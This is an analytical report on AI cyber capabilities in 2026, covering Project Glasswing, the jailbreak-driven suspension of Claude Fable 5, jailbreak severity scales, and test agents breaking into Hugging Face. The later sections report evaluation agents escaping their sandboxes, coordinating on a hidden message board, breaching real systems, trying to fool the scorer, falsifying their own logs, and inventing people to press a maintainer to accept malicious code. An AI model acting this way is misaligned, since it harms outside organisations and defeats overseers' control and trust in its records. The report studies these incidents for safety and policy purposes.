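Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims difficult to verify. They partly addressed the problem by publishing a hash for each of various findings. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from its string, or to write a second document with the same string.

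Anthropic therefore writes up a flaw, publishes only its hash, and releases the write-up when the embargo ends. Anyone can then hash the write-up and check that the result matches the published hash. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) sets out the rules for its public ledger of these hashes. Anthropic never removes a hash, even if it later withdraws the finding, so it can't quietly drop its mistakes.

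A matching hash proves that Anthropic had that exact document when the hash appeared, but not that the flaw was real or serious. The dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash, so only someone who saved an old copy of the ledger can confirm the timing. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the ledger went without an update for about three months over the summer.

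### The UK institute's simulated attack

The best early outside evidence came from the British government. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes an attack on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

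In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain the difference from the April version (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37). A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment, provides better evidence of improvement. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published that month, reports that the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, after the April version had failed to complete it.

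The institute says its simulations have no active defenders (in war-game terms, no blue team) and lack security software that real networks often have. The model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The networks are small, and the attacker starts with access to them. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, but it could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It plans to add monitoring and real-time responses to later tests.

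### Warning or advertisement?

Anthropic argued for speaking publicly because defenders outside the programme also needed to prepare. They could install updates faster and tighten their settings without using the model. A secret briefing like the Paraphrase Project's would not have reached them, and more than 50 organisations would have struggled to keep the secret for ten months. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the long run. They point to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input to make it crash. People once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, but defenders now depend on them.

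But the announcement also showed attackers what was possible. The technical post outlined how Anthropic had organised the search and what it cost, which could help anyone with a comparable model. This is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, though probably a modest one, because AI companies had been reporting progress in hacking for months and the outline is of little use without a capable model.

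Critics also noticed that the warning was good for business. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained of "fear-based marketing" around restricted models, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*. He was not a neutral critic, since OpenAI was finalising a similar model for release to a small set of companies, as Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on the day of the launch. Still, Anthropic's partners were to pay for the model once their credits ran out. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* points out that the June expansion also coincided with a confidential filing for a stock-market listing and a funding round that valued the company at $965 billion.

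A claim made with a commercial motive may still be true, but checking it is more important, and outsiders could check very little. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that there was "something fishy" about the data and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem.

Anthropic's April figure for the accuracy of the model's severity ratings was a poor guide to later findings. Outside reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that by 22 May reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws but rated only 62.4% as high or critical. The samples differ, so the 89% and 62.4% figures are not strictly comparable. Anthropic still expected the scans it had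 already done to yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software.

### How long the lead lasted

By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the AI Security Institute saw a trend across the industry.

In June, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It explained that early comparisons had used a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one partners received. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, into one scale. On that scale, the partners' version was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). This suggests a lead of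 roughly four months over OpenAI, though the intervals overlap.

Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws publicly recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But those organisations were also spending far more on the search, partly with credits from Anthropic, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of Anthropic's published examples. This is weak evidence, because recognising an already announced flaw is easier than finding it. A better test was curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

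Anthropic partly lifted the restriction in June by releasing a public version, which it soon had to suspend. By October it was offering Mythos models to security professionals through three tiers of access. So the strictest withholding lasted about two months, and the lead in writing exploits lasted perhaps a few months longer.

### More flaws than people can fix

The value of that time depends on how much defenders repaired. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for open-source software on a dashboard. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the first figures on a security mailing list, so later totals can be compared with them.

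| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of real flaws that maintainers have fixed is probably higher than 12%, because some reports were recent and others were false alarms. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a lower count of 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, 15 of them added since September.

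Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. But only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported by then had been patched. If the average covers only those 75, it reflects the quickest repairs and would rise as slower repairs were completed.

Organisations that own their code and employ programmers moved faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox after testing the model. Business customers using a weaker public model patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own software within three weeks. Open-source maintainers often do this work unpaid, and several told Anthropic they were overwhelmed. Some asked it to report flaws more slowly. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* says that the rate of security reports at curl had doubled in a year, and argues that looking for flaws will fail as a strategy if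 nobody considers whether projects can respond.

Checking the reports is a large part of the work. By November outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found, and judged 94.2% of the ones they reviewed to be real. But maintainers also received 3,225 reports that these firms had not reviewed. Some maintainers had asked for everything at once. In October Anthropic launched a free scanner that sends maintainers reports with proposed fixes but leaves the checking to them (Gooding, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*, 2026). Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports his project had received and found that 19 described no vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Curl is an unusually hard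 target, so other projects may see fewer false alarms.

VulnCheck also linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. It presents this as a sign that the results are underwhelming. But the number would also be low if maintainers had patched the flaws before attackers learned of them, so one can't tell from it whether the programme has done much good.

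AI developers have started to pay for some of the repair work. In June about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, founded Akrites, which *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes as a shared response team with a single disclosure process for critical open-source projects. In August Anthropic added a $35 million fund for open-source security, announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

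### Shorter embargoes

The same models also shorten the time between a patch and an attack. Anthropic's team reported in June that Mythos Preview could turn recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. Users who wait a month to install an update therefore take a greater risk than they used to.

*Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* will cut Anthropic's 90-day embargo to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days. Rescorla's formula offers one reason for the change, because attackers become more likely to find the same flaw independently as more people get capable models. But volunteer maintainers may not be able to work faster, and details of some flaws may become public before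 the projects have a fix.

Anthropic also promises not to send a project large numbers of reports without first trying to agree on a manageable pace. This protects maintainers, but the embargo starts only when Anthropic reports a flaw. Until then, no deadline applies, and the people who could fix the flaw don't know about it. In November Anthropic said it had many confirmed flaws it had not yet reported because it lacked the capacity.

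## The suspension of Claude Fable 5, June 2026: how serious is a jailbreak?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a successor to Mythos Preview in two versions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5 was the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, and was available to anyone. If those safeguards failed, the public would have a model that Anthropic ranked above all but the most skilled human security experts. Three days later the US government restricted both versions because somebody had reportedly got past the safeguards, and Anthropic switched both versions off. Officials, Anthropic and outside experts disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and the AI industry had no agreed way to measure a jailbreak's severity.

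### The order and its reversal

The times below are US Eastern and come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, which relies largely on unnamed sources.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
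| 11 June, night | Amazon tells administration officials that its researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 12 June, 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives an export-control order |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access |
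| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Export controls restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. This order covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on the spot, so it suspended access for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check nationality.

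### Who told whom

Amazon was an unlikely company to trigger the suspension, because it is a major investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner. Axios reports that Amazon made the Thursday-night call, and that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. An Amazon spokesperson would not discuss the details but said that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks, which leaves open whether officials had approached Amazon first.

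It is also unclear when Anthropic learned of the finding. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had dismissed the problem as isolated, which implies that it knew enough to act. A source at Anthropic said the 1 pm call mentioned a "national security threat" but gave no details. That evening, Anthropic said that the order did not explain the concern either and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. By then Anthropic had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order. Neither Axios nor Anthropic says whether Amazon had sent Anthropic the finding before speaking to the government, as coordinated disclosure would have required.

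### Three views of the bypass

The administration objected mainly to Anthropic's response. According to the source who spoke to Axios, the order would not have come if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access, but the company was "overly confident". An administration official said other developers' models did not count as national security threats because they did not surpass the standard set by Mythos.

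Anthropic said the bypass was narrow. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could produce the exploit, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic therefore saw no sign that the technique had unlocked anything unique to Mythos. It also warned that recalling models over findings like this would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

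Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. In her reading, the researchers had found flaws by asking the kind of questions defenders normally ask. She thought every AI model needed to be able to give this kind of help, because defenders could not otherwise keep up with attackers.

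Officials and Anthropic were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic's comparison shows that other models could find the flaws described in Amazon's report, but it does not rule out that the same technique could get more out of Fable 5. Karger and Schell made a similar point about Multics in 1974, when they treated the flaws they had found as a minimum. An official who thought of Fable 5 as Mythos with added safeguards had some reason to worry that the safeguards were faulty, even if the first output obtained by bypassing them was worthless. Testing that worry meant pushing the technique further, and the government has published no evidence that anyone did so before the order.

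Anthropic had also encouraged the alarm by saying throughout April that a model of this class was too dangerous to release. In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine agrees with the company that the bypass was minor at most, though it admits knowing few of the specifics. It adds that the US government had in effect treated the model as the cyber-weapon that Anthropic's own descriptions suggested.

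### What rests on Anthropic's word

Anthropic ran the comparison with other models itself. Moussouris's opinion gives the comparison some independent support, since she could see what the researchers had asked for, but Anthropic had given her the report.

Anthropic's two accounts also differ on exploit code. On 12 June the company described a demonstration that identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It mentioned exploit code only on 30 June, when it still called the whole affair routine defensive work. Yet in early July Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's safeguards should block, which includes writing exploits. A defender may need such code to prove that a flaw is real, and the weaker models could write it too. Still, by Anthropic's own rules, the demonstration went beyond harmless requests that the safeguards would have blocked out of caution.

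Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies, to stop the technique, and says it blocks more than 99% of attempts. As with DNA screening, a high detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, and Anthropic says only that the classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than before. If Moussouris is right about what the researchers asked, some of those harmless requests come from people trying to secure their own software.

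Anthropic also reports that testers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic relays this opinion without any test results, so it is weaker evidence than a report from CAISI would be.

On 29 July, the research organisation FAR.AI published better outside evidence. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to make each of four leading models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reports that less than $300 was enough to jailbreak either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. This supports Anthropic's claim that its safeguards were unusually strong. But FAR.AI published four weeks after the relaunch, so the result may be stronger evidence about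 the new safeguards than about those that Amazon got past.

### The terms of the return

As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised to give designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with its own staff on hand during tests. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. These commitments are voluntary. The company said it wanted strong regulation instead, under which a government could block an unsafe release through a clear legal process.

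One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", and an official said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. Techzine reports that OpenAI staggered the release of its GPT-5.6 models instead of making them fully public at once, apparently because of the suspension of Fable 5.

### What Fable 5 is supposed to refuse

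To judge a jailbreak, one has to know what the safeguards were protecting. Anthropic sorts requests about computer security into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can identify legitimate users |
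| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, responding to an intrusion | Allow |

The classifiers cannot sort perfectly, so Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A user who gets an answer to one of them has technically beaten the safeguards but gained little. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and classes Amazon's finding as one. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic, nobody had found one for Fable 5 by 30 June, after thousands of hours of red teaming before the launch.

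Searching for software flaws appears twice in the table. Anthropic wants to block it when Fable 5 can find something that other models can't, and otherwise prefers to allow it so that defenders can fix what it finds. The right response therefore depends on what competing models can do at the time. This rule is hard to apply in advance, because nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until some model has found it.

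### Anthropic's severity scale

With the same post, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with its Glasswing partners. A developer could use the scale to decide which report to deal with first, and a government could use it to decide whether a finding justified stepping in. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that CJS was modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

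Raters score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is uplift under another name. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Output that is often wrong scores lower, because the attacker must know enough to pick out the good answers.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or kinds of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
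- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once the attacker has the technique. A jailbreak that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets the full score.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse. Capability gain is about whether the chatbot's answer helps someone who is already good at hacking, while ease of weaponization is about whether the attacker needs to be good at manipulating chatbots. A jailbreak can be very simple to use and still produce nothing that a competent hacker wants.

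Raters add the scores together unless capability gain is zero:

If G = 0, the level is CJS-0.

If G > 0, the sum G + B + W + D determines the level.

Here G is capability gain, B is breadth, W is ease of weaponization and D is discoverability. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A textbook illustration of a common attack on databases is CJS-0, because anyone can find it in a tutorial.

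Raters may raise the calculated level, for example if the developer has no quick way to stop the technique, but may not lower it. This is a sensible precaution, because the developer will often do the scoring and has an interest in a low rating. But it only helps once the score is above zero. A developer who wanted a low rating would argue about capability gain, where a single judgement can end the process.

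On Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would be CJS-0, since weaker models could do the same things. An official who suspected that the technique could do more would have credited it with some capability gain and scored it on the other axes too. Using the scale would have made clear that settling the disagreement required testing whether the technique could produce anything weaker models could not.

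### Log4Shell before and after disclosure

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The flaw was in Log4j, a free logging program built into a huge number of Java applications, and it let attackers run their own code on affected servers.

If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell just before then, when no other tool could, the attacker would have had a way into servers around the world that no defender knew about, so capability gain would have been high. But if the jailbreak had worked only for this flaw, breadth would have been 0, and the total might have looked modest for something so dangerous. Anthropic therefore lets raters raise the level when a single output is severe enough, and gives the example of a new, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

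If somebody jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw, the capability gain is zero, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it. The scoring therefore stops at CJS-0, however easy the jailbreak is and however many people know about it. The model has done the same thing in both cases, but the baseline for measuring capability gain has changed.

The classroom exercise at MIT in 2023 had no such baseline. A scale that begins with one should prevent a lot of false alarms.

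### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, released Version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Like Anthropic's draft, it covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test the framework on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Forum advises against relying on it until then.

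The Forum also uses four scores, each from 0 to 3. Two describe severity (capability gain and capability scope) and two describe likelihood (ease of deployment and ease of discovery). The table follows the description in Tom's Hardware.

| Score | A 0 means | A 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models or tools offer | Attacks about as capable as those of a model with no safeguards |
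| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and cannot be adapted | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer it | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes a great deal of computing, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Tom's Hardware calls the two schemes "strikingly similar" but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write the Forum's. Techzine had complained in the summer that Anthropic was trying to write the rules for the whole industry. The suspicion is fair, because the axis that can end the scoring is the one on which Anthropic defended itself in June. But measuring harm against a baseline is a much older practice than the dispute over Fable 5, and it can be a good test even if Anthropic had a poor motive for proposing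 it.

Adding scores can rank a less serious jailbreak above a more serious one, and the schemes handle this weakness differently. Suppose one jailbreak offers an attacker only a slight gain but is broad, easy and public, with scores of 1, 3, 3 and 3. Another gives the attacker nearly everything an unguarded model could do, but only for one target and only if the attacker is an expert, with scores of 3, 0, 0 and 0. Addition gives the first a total of 10 and the second a total of 3, which looks wrong if the second could bring down a hospital's network. The Forum reportedly treats capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, which should bring the two totals closer together. Anthropic's raters can use their discretion to raise the second jailbreak's rating but cannot lower the first's.

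Kumari also reports an objection from Microsoft that neither scheme fully answers. Microsoft judges an incident by its consequences, such as whether an intruder got unauthorised access, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. The same technique may do much more harm in an agent that can open a company's files than in a chatbot that only writes text. A company therefore can't judge the risk to its own agent from a single score for the technique.

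### The trouble with a moving baseline

Both schemes measure capability gain against the tools attackers have at the time, so the same jailbreak can score lower next year. That is the right approach for deciding what to fix this week, because a developer with 50 reports should not spend its time on a jailbreak that only gives attackers what a free tool already does.

But a score can fall for two different reasons. Log4Shell scores zero today because it is public and scanners detect it, so defenders have had years to find and repair it. A score also falls when a rival company releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards. That release gives attackers a new tool without helping defenders, yet it makes the next jailbreak of a well-guarded model count as less serious than the last one.

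FAR.AI's results show how easily this could happen. If an attacker can get Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro to help for less than $300, then attackers realistically already have those models' abilities. A rater who counts those abilities will give a low score to any jailbreak of Fable 5 that unlocks the same ones. Leaving them out would make the score a less accurate measure of what an attacker gains.

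Open-weight models also raise the baseline, and nobody can withdraw them once they are released. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. A jailbreak that unlocked that level of skill could therefore have had a high capability gain in February and almost none in June, even if nobody had fixed it.

The problem becomes worse when two developers each measure their own jailbreak against what the other's jailbroken model already provides. Suppose, with invented figures, that ordinary tools give attackers 3 units of capability, and that two companies' models each give them 8 once jailbroken. If only one model has a known jailbreak, that jailbreak adds 8 − 3 = 5. Once both have one, each adds 8 − 8 = 0. Both companies can then correctly report a gain of zero, although attackers have 5 more units than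 they would if both companies fixed their models. If only one company fixes its model, attackers lose nothing, so neither has much reason to go first.

Shevlane and Dafoe's advice on publication, to ask what one would want the whole field to do, also applies to jailbreaks. It would mean keeping the relative score for setting priorities and adding a minimum standard that does not fall when competitors do badly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes such a standard, built entirely from defences that developers already run in their own products. The Forum's approach partly meets the need for such a standard. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum does not regard a score of zero as harmless and wants developers to handle such jailbreaks through their ordinary policies and security ratings.

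Raters could also record the date of each score and the tools they compared the jailbreak with. They could then score it again against the tools available on a fixed earlier date. The difference between the two scores would show how much attackers had gained from other developers' models in the meantime. This would take little extra work, because raters have to choose comparison tools anyway.

### What publishing does to the score

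Publishing a jailbreak raises its rating under both schemes. In Anthropic's draft, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score 0 for discoverability, but it gets the full score once it is public. On the Forum's scale, publication can add up to 3 points, which would be a quarter of the maximum if raters add the four scores.

Rating a jailbreak as more serious once it is published reflects the risk accurately, since more people can use it, but it also changes the incentives of researchers and developers. If a developer ignores a report, the researcher could publish the technique to force a higher rating and perhaps a faster repair. The critics of CERT/CC applied the same kind of pressure in the 1990s. Secrecy, in turn, lowers the rating of a jailbreak the developer has not fixed, which makes the delay look reasonable even though the technique still works for anyone who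 finds it independently.

Amazon's bypass shows another problem with Anthropic's wording. The draft gives the full score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, and 0 to one that takes months of specialist work "and/or" stays confidential with a trusted reporter. By all accounts the bypass was simple, and at first only Amazon and the people it had told knew about it, so it would get the full score under the first rule and 0 under the second. Raters should follow the first, because one finder's promise of silence doesn't stop someone else from trying something equally simple.

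By the time Fable 5 was about to return, Techzine had printed what was reportedly the wording of the request, so anyone could look it up. If Anthropic was right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, the rating would have stayed at zero even with the wording public.

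## The Hugging Face break-in, July 2026: when a simulated attack reaches real systems

Judging how much a jailbreak matters requires knowing what the model could do without safeguards. AI developers and government institutes test this by switching the safeguards off and giving the model something to attack. In 2026, several of these tests reached real computers. In the most serious case, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets.

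### What a cyber evaluation simulates

A cyber evaluation gives an AI agent a target to break into and records how far the agent gets. In ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face incident, each of the 898 tasks involves a program with a known flaw. The agent must use the flaw to retrieve hidden data called a flag. A cyber range, such as the UK institute's "The Last Ones", is a whole simulated network.

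In a cyber evaluation, only the target is simulated. The agent writes and runs real attack code, which may work just as well against a company's machines. The test remains a simulation only while the agent stays inside its sandbox, an isolated computer that limits what it can reach. At Millennium Challenge, by contrast, red's missiles existed only in a computer, so no mistake by exercise control could have sunk a real ship. A cyber evaluation is more like a live-fire exercise, in which the shells are real and somebody has to keep people off the range.

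### The attack

The dates below come from OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and from the longer technical report OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to an ExploitGym run and advise that nobody needs to stop it |
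| 4 to 6 July | Agents overload an internal service, and OpenAI investigates and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network starts an investigation |
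| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of internal data. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. According to an account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The company found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. By 19 July, agents had also gained full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI.

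OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine what the agents had done. Two came from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model whose safeguards OpenAI had switched off for the test.

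Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board. But of the 533 that had been active on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

### Why the agents did it

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into with the flaw the agent is told to use. METR found that agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Within hours the agents had worked out the correct flags, but they had also read the published ExploitGym paper and inferred that the automatic scorer would check how they got the flags. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, rather than to steal answers.

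OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents could have handed in the flags they already had and received full marks.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for answers, calling looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident, although it also describes the agents' mistake about the scorer. If the agents were mainly looking for answers, testers could remove much of the incentive by keeping answers off the internet. That would do little if the agents were mainly trying to fool the scorer, in which case giving them solvable tasks would help more.

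Both organisations blame the impossible tasks. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. That is 22% of the test, but those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

If the developers' estimate is right, OpenAI's models had also "solved" some tasks that nobody can solve in the intended way. They may have cheated on those too, since the scorer did not check for it.

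METR later examined the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked. Agents noted that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the group's research to be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". A few refused, including one that OpenAI quotes as calling the activity "clearly unethical" before it left. This reasoning contradicts an early report by Fortune (2026), which suggested that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task.

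METR and OpenAI also disagree about the agents' attempts to falsify records of their own actions. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all of them small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own, so it could not respond. The disagreement needs to be resolved because investigators of any future incident will depend on the same kind of records.

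METR's conclusions about motive are less certain than its counts. The researchers had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. The same model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had misled the researchers.

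### Anthropic and the UK institute look at their own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to another company's misconfigured test environment. The models, Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had all wrongly assumed that they were still in a simulation, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Paganini's *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (2026) notes that they behaved differently from one another once there were signs that the targets were real.

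Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs and found the three incidents in six of them, the earliest in April, according to figures quoted by Willison (2026). That is about one run in 23,500. This rate is weak evidence of how a model behaves when it has a way out, because the total presumably includes many runs in which the agent never had one.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar problem on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence that the actions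 caused harm.

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they had not escaped. It is also unclear how far they understood that the people they were dealing with were real.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, but this isn't a fair comparison of the two models because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single line of activity that one agent began.

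### What exercise control would have required

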